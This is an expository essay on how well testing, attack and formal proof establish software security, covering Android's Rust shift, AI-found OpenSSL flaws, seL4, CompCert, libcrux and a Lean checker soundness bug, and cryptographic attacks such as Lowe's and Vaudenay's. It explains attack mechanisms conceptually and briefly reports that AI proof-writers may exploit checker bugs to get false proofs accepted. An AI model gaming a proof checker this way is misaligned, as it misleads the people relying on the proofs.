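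Later evidence supports the more hopeful view of old code, but not of new code. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became more secure over time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. Developers on both projects kept making similar mistakes, especially in managing memory.

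The answer from Rescorla's formula can change because C_pub depends on how quickly people patch. He recommended automatic patching to reduce C_pub. Phones and browsers now update themselves, so publishing a flaw in one of them should do less harm than it did in 2004.

### Removing a class of flaw

Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, which stop a program from using memory outside the area set aside for its data or memory it has already released. Memory errors of this kind accounted for about 70% of serious vulnerabilities across the industry.

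Google left most of the old code alone because older code tends to have fewer flaws. If flaws last 2.5 years on average and disappear at a steady rate, five-year-old code has e^(−5/2.5), or about 14%, as many flaws per line as new code. Rewriting it would remove relatively few flaws. But if new code stops adding memory flaws, the total falls as developers find and fix the old ones.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws as a share of Android's vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety flaws |
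|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected in September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – |

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common. If the counts and the percentages cover the same flaws, Android's total fell from about 290 vulnerabilities to about 150, while other kinds of flaw rose from about 70 to about 110. Memory-safe languages removed most memory-safety flaws but did not obviously reduce the others.

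Google was measuring its own work and was also improving its older code in other ways, so the new languages may not explain the whole decline. But the timing fits the switch to those languages, and the decline was faster than Google's simulation had predicted.

Rust is the most important of the new languages for Android's low-level code. Suppose one part of a program gives up the memory holding a customer's name, and another part later tries to print the name. By then the memory may contain something an attacker put there. A C compiler will usually accept this program. In Rust, every piece of data has one owner at a time, and other parts of the program can only borrow it. The compiler checks that no part borrows the data for longer than the owner keeps it, so it rejects this program before it can run. It also checks that no part changes the data while another is reading it. The position a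 program will access in an array may not be known in advance, so Rust adds a check that stops the program if it tries to go past the end.

These checks come from type theory, a branch of logic that studies how to label the parts of a program so that consistent labels rule out certain errors. Rust's ownership rules draw on an older theory, linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987 and in which a proof can use up its assumptions. In 2018, Ralf Jung and colleagues published RustBelt, a computer-checked proof that a simplified version of Rust's rules prevents memory errors. Programmers had already been using the stable version of Rust for more than two years.

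The Rust compiler in effect produces a small proof that ordinary Rust code is memory-safe each time it compiles that code. This avoids several of the problems that defeated the Orange Book's developers. Nobody has to write a specification, because memory safety means the same thing for every program. The proof does not go out of date, because the compiler repeats it after every change. It also covers the program itself, whereas A1 covered only the design. But it proves much less. A memory-safe Rust program can still let a programmer with a Secret clearance read a Top Secret file.

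Rust also saved Google's programmers time. Vander Stoep reports that they spent about 25% less time reviewing changes written in Rust than changes in C++, and had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Honeywell, by contrast, had to ask customers to pay extra for SCOMP's proof, though that proof guaranteed more than Rust does.

Google estimates that its Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as its C and C++ code. The estimate is based on one flaw, the near miss in CrabbyAVIF, in about five million lines. With a count that small, the true figure could be five or six, but Rust would still have roughly 900 times fewer flaws per line. A bigger concern is that people have had decades to find flaws in the C code and only a few years to search the Rust. Even so, the age of the code alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

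### AI finds the old flaws

On January 27, 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. Experts had audited and fuzzed the library for years, but AISLE's AI system found all 12. The most serious was another case of data running past the end of an array, and an attacker could trigger it without any key. Three of the flaws were introduced between 1998 and 2000.

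These three flaws are hard to reconcile with the idea that flaws disappear at a steady rate. With an average life of 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 22,000 would last 25 years, so three survivors would mean that OpenSSL had started with about 66,000 flaws. Google also cites an academic study that found longer lifetimes, averaging about four years, but these would still imply about 1,400 flaws at the start. It is much more likely that some flaws are far harder to find than others, and that decades of testing had removed mainly the easy ones.

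Years of testing are therefore good evidence that a program has few flaws of the kind its testers could find, but much weaker evidence about what a new method will find. Another of the 12 flaws left the last few bytes of some messages unencrypted. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss this flaw because it doesn't cause one.

AISLE was describing its own success, but OpenSSL's maintainers had no reason to favor it, and they accepted all the flaws. AISLE acknowledges that nobody knows how many remain, so the number found does not measure how much safer OpenSSL has become.

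In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* (Galois, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. The total does not show how much of the increase came from Mythos, because Mozilla used several models and may also have searched harder.

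Android's patches also jumped. Google fixed 216 flaws in November 2026, up from 25 in October, the Japanese news site 窓の杜 reported in *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026). *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the worst of the flaws let an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything. Android's code cannot have become nine times worse in a month, so the jump must reflect how people searched for flaws or when Google released the fixes. A monthly count cannot separate these two explanations.

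Galois, a formal verification company, argues that defenders will lose a race to patch because attackers need only one usable flaw, and that defenders should use AI to write proofs instead. AISLE expects faster discovery to favour defenders. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. That raises p in Rescorla's formula, which suggests that finding and fixing flaws early becomes more valuable to defenders. In one small example of overlap, a human researcher independently reported one of the 12 OpenSSL flaws 33 days after AISLE did.

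But models that are better at exploiting flaws also raise C_pub, because attackers can use them to turn a published patch into a working attack before everyone has installed the patch. A head start like Project Glasswing helps with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if the people who run the software install fixes quickly.

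## Do formally verified systems withstand attack?

The proved parts of formally verified systems have stood up well to attack. Attackers and testers have found flaws instead in specifications, unverified code, assumptions about the hardware and the proof tools. For most of this history, few systems had enough proof for the question to matter to ordinary users, because each proof took specialists years. In 2026 AI greatly reduced the work needed to produce a proof.

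### The seL4 kernel

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the kind of code proof that the UCLA group had left unfinished. They verified seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants particular rights.

The team proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel never does anything its specification does not allow. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. For the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, the levels looked roughly like this:

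1. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run.
2. The executable specification fixes a particular method of choosing, with queues and priorities.
3. The C code builds those queues out of pointers in memory.

The team proved that the abstract specification allows everything the executable specification can do, and that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do. The C code therefore never picks a program that isn't ready. They did the same for every call programs can make to the kernel. To do this, they had to show that the C code never runs past the end of an array, follows an invalid pointer or loops forever.

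The step from the executable specification to the C code exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them.

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure, so the team then proved that, on a suitably configured system, programs cannot change data without the right capability and the kernel satisfies a version of noninterference. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues extended the proof to machine code for ARM processors. They translated the compiled kernel back into logic and used automatic solvers to compare each function with the C original. If a compiler had inserted a trap door into one of those functions, as Karger and Schell had feared, the comparison would have failed.

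*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures for verifying seL4: 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Klein and colleagues attributed 11 of the 20 years to seL4 itself and the rest to tools that later projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, the team verified about two lines of C per person per day, or between three and four excluding the work on tools. Specialists in the 1980s had estimated two to six. Better tools had let people prove harder properties of harder programs, but the work was still slow.

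The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code all worked correctly. For ARM, Sewell's proof removed the assumption about the compiler. The proofs did not cover timing leaks.

### Red teams against aircraft

The best-known attacks on a system running seL4 took place in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles and a red team to attack the vehicles before and after. The vehicles included two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, and the red team took over both at the start.

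The engineers rewrote the quadcopter's flight software in languages that rule out memory errors, and later versions used seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground. The red team had the rebuilt quadcopter's source code but could not find a way in. On Little Bird, the engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and confined less trusted software to separate partitions. In the summer of 2015, the red team had six weeks to attack Little Bird. DARPA gave them control of the partition that ran the camera, as if they had already broken into it. They could damage that partition but not get out of it or disrupt the flight.

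The Anderson panel had warned that an owner learns little from a failed attack, but the Little Bird result is somewhat stronger evidence because it followed from the seL4 proofs. Under those proofs, a program without the right capabilities should be unable to leave its partition, and a skilled team tried for six weeks to refute this and failed. But the engineers had changed the programming languages, the layout of the system and the kernel at the same time. DARPA did not test a helicopter with the same partitions and an unverified kernel, so the trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proof.

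### Random programs for compilers

A study of compilers provides the comparison that the aircraft trials lacked, although it looked for accidental flaws rather than staging attacks. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. Each generated program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers and ran every version. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler had translated the program wrongly.

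Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The compilers tested included CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France had verified by proving that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. The proofs were eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

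The mistranslations in CompCert came from two places. Several arose in the unverified front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the verified part. Two more came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction on that processor stores an offset in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected it, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

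Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the equivalent code. They used about six years of processor time trying to make the latest version of CompCert mistranslate a program, and failed. Because they ran the same test on verified and unverified compilers, their results are stronger evidence for the value of proof than the HACMS trials.

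### Three distributed systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems that keep data consistent across several computers even when some fail. They found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests. Some crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong answers.

None of the bugs was in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk. For example, a proof might assume that a message arrives complete or not at all, but the connecting code might mishandle a message that arrives in pieces. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, where a bug could cause an incorrect program to be accepted.

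The researchers then built a testing kit aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, so the developers could have found most of them with fairly modest tests if they had known where to look.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attack on the processors in most of the world's computers. In the Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a byte of kernel memory that it isn't allowed to access. The processor runs the next few instructions before it finishes checking the program's permissions. Those instructions use the secret byte to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory and load its contents. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the loaded contents stay in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The program then times a read from each of the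 256 places, and the fastest read reveals the byte. In Spectre attacks, an attacker induces another program or the kernel to leave similar traces.

seL4's proofs were still valid after this disclosure, because they were about a simplified processor whose timing reveals nothing. Their owners simply could not rely on them for as much as before. The developers changed the version for Intel processors so that user programs' memory maps left out most of the kernel. Later in 2018 Gernot Heiser, who led the seL4 group, argued with two colleagues that no operating system can reliably stop such leaks until chip makers promise more about how their hardware behaves over time.

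In 1980, Walker rated hardware instructions a low risk and recommended testing them. But such tests would not have exposed Meltdown, because every instruction gave the result specified in the manual. Meltdown relied on how long instructions took, which the manual did not specify.

### lean-zip

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proofs about it. One of their theorems is that decompressing any data lean-zip has compressed returns the original, provided the original was smaller than a gigabyte. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed. An attacker would send a malicious file made some other way, and the protection against that comes mostly from Lean's own rules, which prevent memory errors in ordinary Lean code.

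*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. A malicious 156-byte file could set n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The sum then wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and tried to read in far more. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no proof covered. The reader accepted a file's stated size of several exabytes without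 checking it, tried to allocate that much memory and crashed.

Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. The test lasted only nineteen hours, and some of OpenSSL's flaws went undetected through more than two decades of scrutiny. But programs of this kind have a long history of memory errors, and the same fuzzers found bugs in the surrounding unverified code within a night.

### libcrux

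A dispute over the encryption library libcrux reflected less well on verification. Its maker, Cryspen, had advertised it as formally verified, but in November 2025 a user found that it produced different keys from the same starting data on different computers. The cause was unverified fallback code for processors that lacked a certain instruction.

In February 2026, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, by the encryption auditing company Symbolic Software, reported more flaws in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. One library, hpke-rs, left out a check that the published standard requires. An attacker could therefore send it a specially chosen public key, force the shared secret to be zero and predict the keys that protected the messages. The library also numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reused numbers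 that must never repeat under one key.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that a proof covers only the verified modules and that the rest needs review and testing like any other code. He admitted that he had introduced the faulty substitute code himself, and wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code.

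The auditors took this as an invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors, all in the part of libcrux that implements ML-KEM, a new encryption standard. One was in the specification of a function that expands a compressed number x of d bits. The standard requires this calculation, rounded down:

(3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

The specification had 1664, apparently copied from the function above, in place of 2^(d−1). For d = 1 and x = 0, it gives 1664 / 2 = 832 instead of the correct answer, 0. The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, which stated that certain numbers fit in one bit when they can be as large as 4,095.

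The running program was correct in the first two cases, and only the specification was wrong. Trying to prove that the two matched would have exposed the error. But Cryspen had set its build system to accept, without checking, the module that linked the program to these specifications. By default, the system also skipped modules that were slow to check, including the one with the false lemma. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed that module as fully verified.

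Bhargavan's statement is true if read narrowly, since nobody had shown that a finished proof covered faulty running code. A customer who relied on the documentation would still have been misled about how much Cryspen had proved. Both companies had a commercial interest, but anyone can check the arithmetic. By June, Kobeissi (2026) had counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs in *Verification Theatre*, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

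### A false proof that Lean accepted

People who trust computer-checked proofs have to trust the checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. In Kleppmann's view, the checker is so small and well verified that it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it.

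On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's checker and Nanoda, a separate checker written by other people, accepted it. Three days later, another Lean user traced the "proof" to a bug. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean's checker failed to confirm that one kind of expression referred to the right type of data. An attacker could prove anything by combining this flaw with two expressions chosen so that the checker would treat them as identical, and Brossard used this method to prove that 0 = 1.

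Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix on the day of the report. The attack needed a malicious program running inside Lean while it processed the proof, so an honest mathematician would have been very unlikely to trigger it by accident. But people usually use a checker so that they don't have to trust the proof's author, and that author may now be an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. De Moura expected more such cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". A second checker also provides less protection than it seems to if both accept the same false proof.

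### Where the flaws were

The failures can be sorted by location. "Unverified code" here includes supporting software such as Lean's runtime, which the proofs take for granted.

| System | Specification | Assumptions about hardware | Unverified code | Proof tool or its settings | Proved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2011) | 0 | 2 | Several | 0 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (2017) | 3 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
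| seL4 (2018) | 0 | Timing leaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lean-zip (2026) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Lean's checker (2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Excluding CompCert and seL4, whose flaws are harder to count, the systems had 32 flaws. Twenty-two were in unverified code, six in specifications and four in proof tools or their setup.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear, because people will always assign a flaw in proved code to one of the other columns. Either the specification permitted the behaviour, an assumption was false, or the proof was invalid. The Csmith study is better evidence because it did not depend on classifying flaws this way. It found mistranslations in the optimisation passes of other compilers but none in CompCert's.

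An attacker can exploit a flaw whether it is inside or outside the verified code. Verification still helps the defender because it leaves much less code to search. Bhargavan gives figures for HACL\*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified source and added 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, users found bugs most often in the connecting code, which is little more than 1% of the total. Testing works best in this situation, where there are few flaws and the defender knows roughly where they are.

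### What testing adds to a proof

Testing can also check the assumptions behind a proof. A test with an input of zero would have exposed the error in libcrux's specification. If the program had contained the same error, a proof alone could not have found it, because the program would have matched the specification.

Some teams now test their mathematical descriptions before they prove anything about them. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents rewrote functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean. The agents ran each Lean version and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results before starting on the proofs, and a second agent had to approve the work. By November 2026 they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the program. A Lean version could still differ from the original on an untested input, but this check would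 probably catch a careless error like the wrong constant in libcrux.

Attempts at proof also find bugs, since the person or AI writing the proof has to account for every case. Andrews and Zhang's project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for flaws that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan credits verification with discovering KyberSlash, a flaw in several implementations of the scheme behind ML-KEM. These implementations divided secret numbers, and the time the division took revealed information about the secret. Cryspen's tools reject source code that does this, but they cannot stop a compiler from introducing a new timing leak or a processor from leaking information through Spectre-style flaws.

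The two kinds of evidence also differ in how people can check them, a difference that Keles (2026) considers important in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Anyone can follow the steps in a tester's bug report and watch the program fail. When a computer has checked a proof, people don't need to read the proof itself, but someone still has to read the specification, the description of the machine and the list of assumptions, and a mistake in any of them can make the result worthless.

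### What the AI-written proofs cover

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that people had missed for years, even though OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that continually fuzzes open-source software, already covered these libraries.

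The researchers started from the existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds data into a library through one entry point. They turned each test into a theorem, that no input at all below a certain size will cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits:

- **Code.** The proofs cover 239 entry points, and not everything in the 123 libraries. Claude first patched some of the code to remove bugs.
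- **Property.** The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
- **Inputs.** The input is smaller than 64 megabytes.
- **Machine.** The program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, accepted the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length as 180 million lines, while Keles's essay gives it as a billion. Either is far more than people could read, but nobody needs to read them if the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one.

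The theorem is much weaker than seL4's. A library could satisfy it and still give the wrong answer every time, as long as it exited normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, explains that logic errors rarely cause the kind of failure that automatic tools detect. A no-crash proof would not have ruled out the unencrypted message endings in OpenSSL, for example. The proofs are also about compiled RISC-V code, so they do not automatically apply to what a compiler produces for the ARM or x86 processors in most phones and laptops.

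Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler, and other teams are extending them to common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Google DeepMind tried to prove more. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove that compiled code from Signal's library keeps messages secret and authentic under stated conditions. Users care about these properties, and a program could easily lack them without ever crashing. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small one-to-one messaging program built from the library and leaves out the rest of the library.

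The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. AI can now produce proofs about programs far larger than the kernels the Anderson panel had in mind, but the amount people must examine may grow too.

### Would cheap proofs have saved the A1 systems?

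The high-security systems of the 1980s cost more than most buyers would pay and were out of date by the time they were released. Proofs that took less work would have helped with both problems. Anthropic said its work on 123 libraries took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because it sets calendar time against labour and a weak property against a strong one, but the change is still very large. On a smaller scale, Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about transaction fees that took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof automatically.

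Honeywell estimated that an A1 rating for the new version of SCOMP would attract at most 5% more customers, which meant one or two more machines if it sold about as well as the original. The company would have broken even on the proof only if it cost no more than the profit on those machines. That was hopeless when specialists verified a few lines a day, but it might be realistic if AI agents could do the work in weeks and repeat it for each new version.

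Low cost would not have saved the VAX kernel, though, because customers also wanted Ethernet and faster machines, and it would not have made banks want rules about clearances. A proof has commercial value only if its specification describes something buyers need. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions have become the bottleneck now that proofs are cheaper. Their employer sells help with this work, but the errors in libcrux's specifications support their argument. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and predicts that this inertia will outlast the problem of cost.

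The software that has benefited most from verification so far fits this account. Every user of an encryption library or file decompressor wants it free of memory errors, so its developers can state that requirement once for everyone. Buyers of A1 systems, by contrast, had to accept a particular policy along with the proof.

When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes easier to advertise a product as "formally verified". A no-crash proof for one entry point could mislead buyers as Windows NT's C2 rating did. Keles wants people to name the verified property and component each time instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles argues that people used to trust the phrase because researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile and other specialists reviewed their work extensively. Neither safeguard works well when an AI system can produce a new proof every day.

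## In cryptography, which came first, theory or attack?

Attack came first. People designed ciphers and broke each other's for centuries before anyone could state exactly what a cipher had to achieve. Mathematicians worked out precise definitions between the 1940s and the early 1990s, and theory succeeded more in cryptography than in operating systems. But most proofs still assume that some problem is hard, which people believe because they have tried to solve it and failed.

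In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that the one-time pad is unbreakable, however much computing power the attacker has. The sender takes a random key as long as the message and flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, an operation called XOR. An eavesdropper learns nothing, because what she sees could decrypt to any message of that length, depending on the key. Shannon also proved that any cipher this strong needs a key at least as long as the messages it protects. Few people can share keys that long, so practical ciphers use short ones, which an attacker with unlimited time could find by trying them all. The security of a practical cipher therefore depends on how much work an attack takes.

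### Security as a game

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security against an attacker with limited time. Cryptographers now usually present their idea as a game:

1. A referee chooses a secret key. If the scheme has a public key for encrypting, the attacker gets that key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The referee tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
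4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time. The attacker's advantage measures how much better she does:

Adv = |2 × Pr(win) − 1|

An attacker's advantage is 0 if they guess blindly and 1 if they are always right. An attacker who wins 60% of games has an advantage of 0.2. A scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

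RSA, a public-key system invented in 1977, fails this test in its original form. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, and the same message always gives the same result. The attacker can therefore encrypt both messages herself, compare the results with what the referee gave her, and win every time. If Alice's message can only be "yes" or "no", RSA in this form does not hide it, even from an attacker who doesn't know the secret key. Goldwasser and Micali fixed this by adding randomness, so that the same message encrypts differently each time.

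To prove a scheme secure, cryptographers use a reduction, an argument that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Take a cipher that works like a one-time pad but stretches a short key into a long string of bits with a program called a generator. The assumption is that no fast test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose Eve nevertheless wins the game 60% of the time when the sender uses each key only once. A researcher can turn her into a test:

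1. Take a string that came either from the generator or from coin tosses.
2. Play the game with Eve, using the string as the pad.
3. Answer "generator" if she guesses correctly and "coin tosses" if she doesn't.

If the string came from coin tosses, the cipher is a one-time pad and Eve wins exactly half the time. If it came from the generator, she wins 60% of the time. The test therefore outputs "generator" 10 percentage points more often when the string came from the generator than when it came from coin tosses. This gap is half Eve's advantage, so her advantage can be at most twice the gap that the best fast test achieves. If that gap is one in a billion, no attacker's advantage exceeds two in a billion.

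The argument covers every method Eve might use, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as she follows the rules of the game. It also depends on having a good enough generator. Nobody has proved that one exists, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

### Three messages and a dishonest friend

Even a very short design can hide a flaw for years. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published protocols, or fixed exchanges of messages, that let two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. Their public-key protocol comes down to three messages once each side has the other's public key:

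1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

In the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, each party seems to show that they can read messages meant for them. Needham and two colleagues analysed the protocol with a special logic in 1989 and missed the flaw that Gavin Lowe published in 1995. Lowe's attack starts when Alice contacts Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user. Mallory decrypts Alice's first message and re-encrypts it for Bob. Bob replies with two numbers, one of them his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them, and Mallory forwards the reply to her. Alice thinks the reply is from Mallory, so she decrypts it and sends Bob's number back encrypted for Mallory. Mallory passes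 the number to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Lowe then modeled the protocol in FDR, a model checker, which explores every state a finite system can reach. With one Alice, one Bob and an attacker who could intercept and forge messages, FDR found the same attack. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice, who expects a reply from Mallory, now sees Bob's name and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired version, and Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would also have appeared in the small one.

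The flaw lasted 17 years partly because people's idea of the attacker changed. Needham and Schroeder had worried about outsiders tampering with messages and assumed that legitimate users would follow the rules. The Air Force's planners had made a similar change when they began to worry about malicious account holders. FDR could try every combination of moves, but only after Lowe had specified that a user could be dishonest and that Bob must not mistake Mallory for Alice.

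### A cipher chosen by attack

The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has no proof that reduces its security to a hard problem. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose a new standard. It accepted 15 candidates and let everyone, including rival designers, attack them. Several were quickly broken. In 2000 NIST chose the entry by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the standard the following year.

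Theory still shaped the design of AES. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which broke several older ciphers by tracking how a small difference between two messages spreads through the encryption. AES repeats a round of scrambling at least ten times, and each round replaces bytes according to a fixed table. Any given change to a byte going into the table produces any given change in the byte coming out with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶. Daemen and Rijmen proved that every pattern of differences must pass through at least 25 of these replacements in four rounds, so the chance that a pair of messages follows a given pattern is at most about (2⁻⁶)²⁵, or 2⁻¹⁵⁰. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible input blocks, too few for an attacker to exploit a pattern that unlikely.

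This proof protects AES against one kind of attack, already discovered by breaking other ciphers. Confidence that AES resists other kinds comes from failed attempts to break it. The best attack known in 2011 on the full cipher with a 128-bit key was only about four times faster than trying every key. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, writes that AES has withstood everything significant since 2001, including a great deal of unpublished testing by the NSA.

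Green also explains why testing by attack alone has worked better for ciphers like AES than for public-key systems. Designers can make a cipher with a shared secret key as messy as they like. A public-key system needs a neat mathematical structure that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret. Cryptographers can use that structure to prove reductions, but attackers can also try to exploit it. Only a handful of suitable structures are known.

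### What the proofs left out

Many ciphers work on blocks of 16 bytes, so senders have to fill up the last block. In a common scheme, a message one byte short gets a single byte with the value 1, a message two bytes short gets two bytes with the value 2, and so on. Senders often encrypted the blocks in a mode called CBC, in which the receiver decrypts each block and XORs the result with the previous encrypted block. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved that CBC was secure in the game described above, provided the underlying cipher was good.

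In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed how to read CBC messages without attacking the cipher, by using servers that responded differently when the padding was wrong. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of the next-to-last ciphertext block, sending the message to the server each time. Most values make the padding invalid, but one of the 256 turns the final byte of the decrypted message into a 1, which is valid padding. If the original value was c and the value that worked was g, the last byte of the plaintext is c XOR g XOR 1. (Another value occasionally works by chance, but the attacker can check for this.) The same method then recovers the next byte. A whole block takes at most 4,096 attempts, whereas a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

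The theorem about CBC was correct, but the attacker in its game never sees how a receiver reacts. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk had also proved that CBC was secure when combined with a check against tampering as in SSL, the web's encryption protocol, but his proof did not cover padding. SSL's successor, TLS, encrypted its error messages, but in 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues got the same information from how long the server took to reply, and recovered an email password in under an hour. Developers evened out the delay, but ten years later Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson found that the remaining difference was big enough to exploit.

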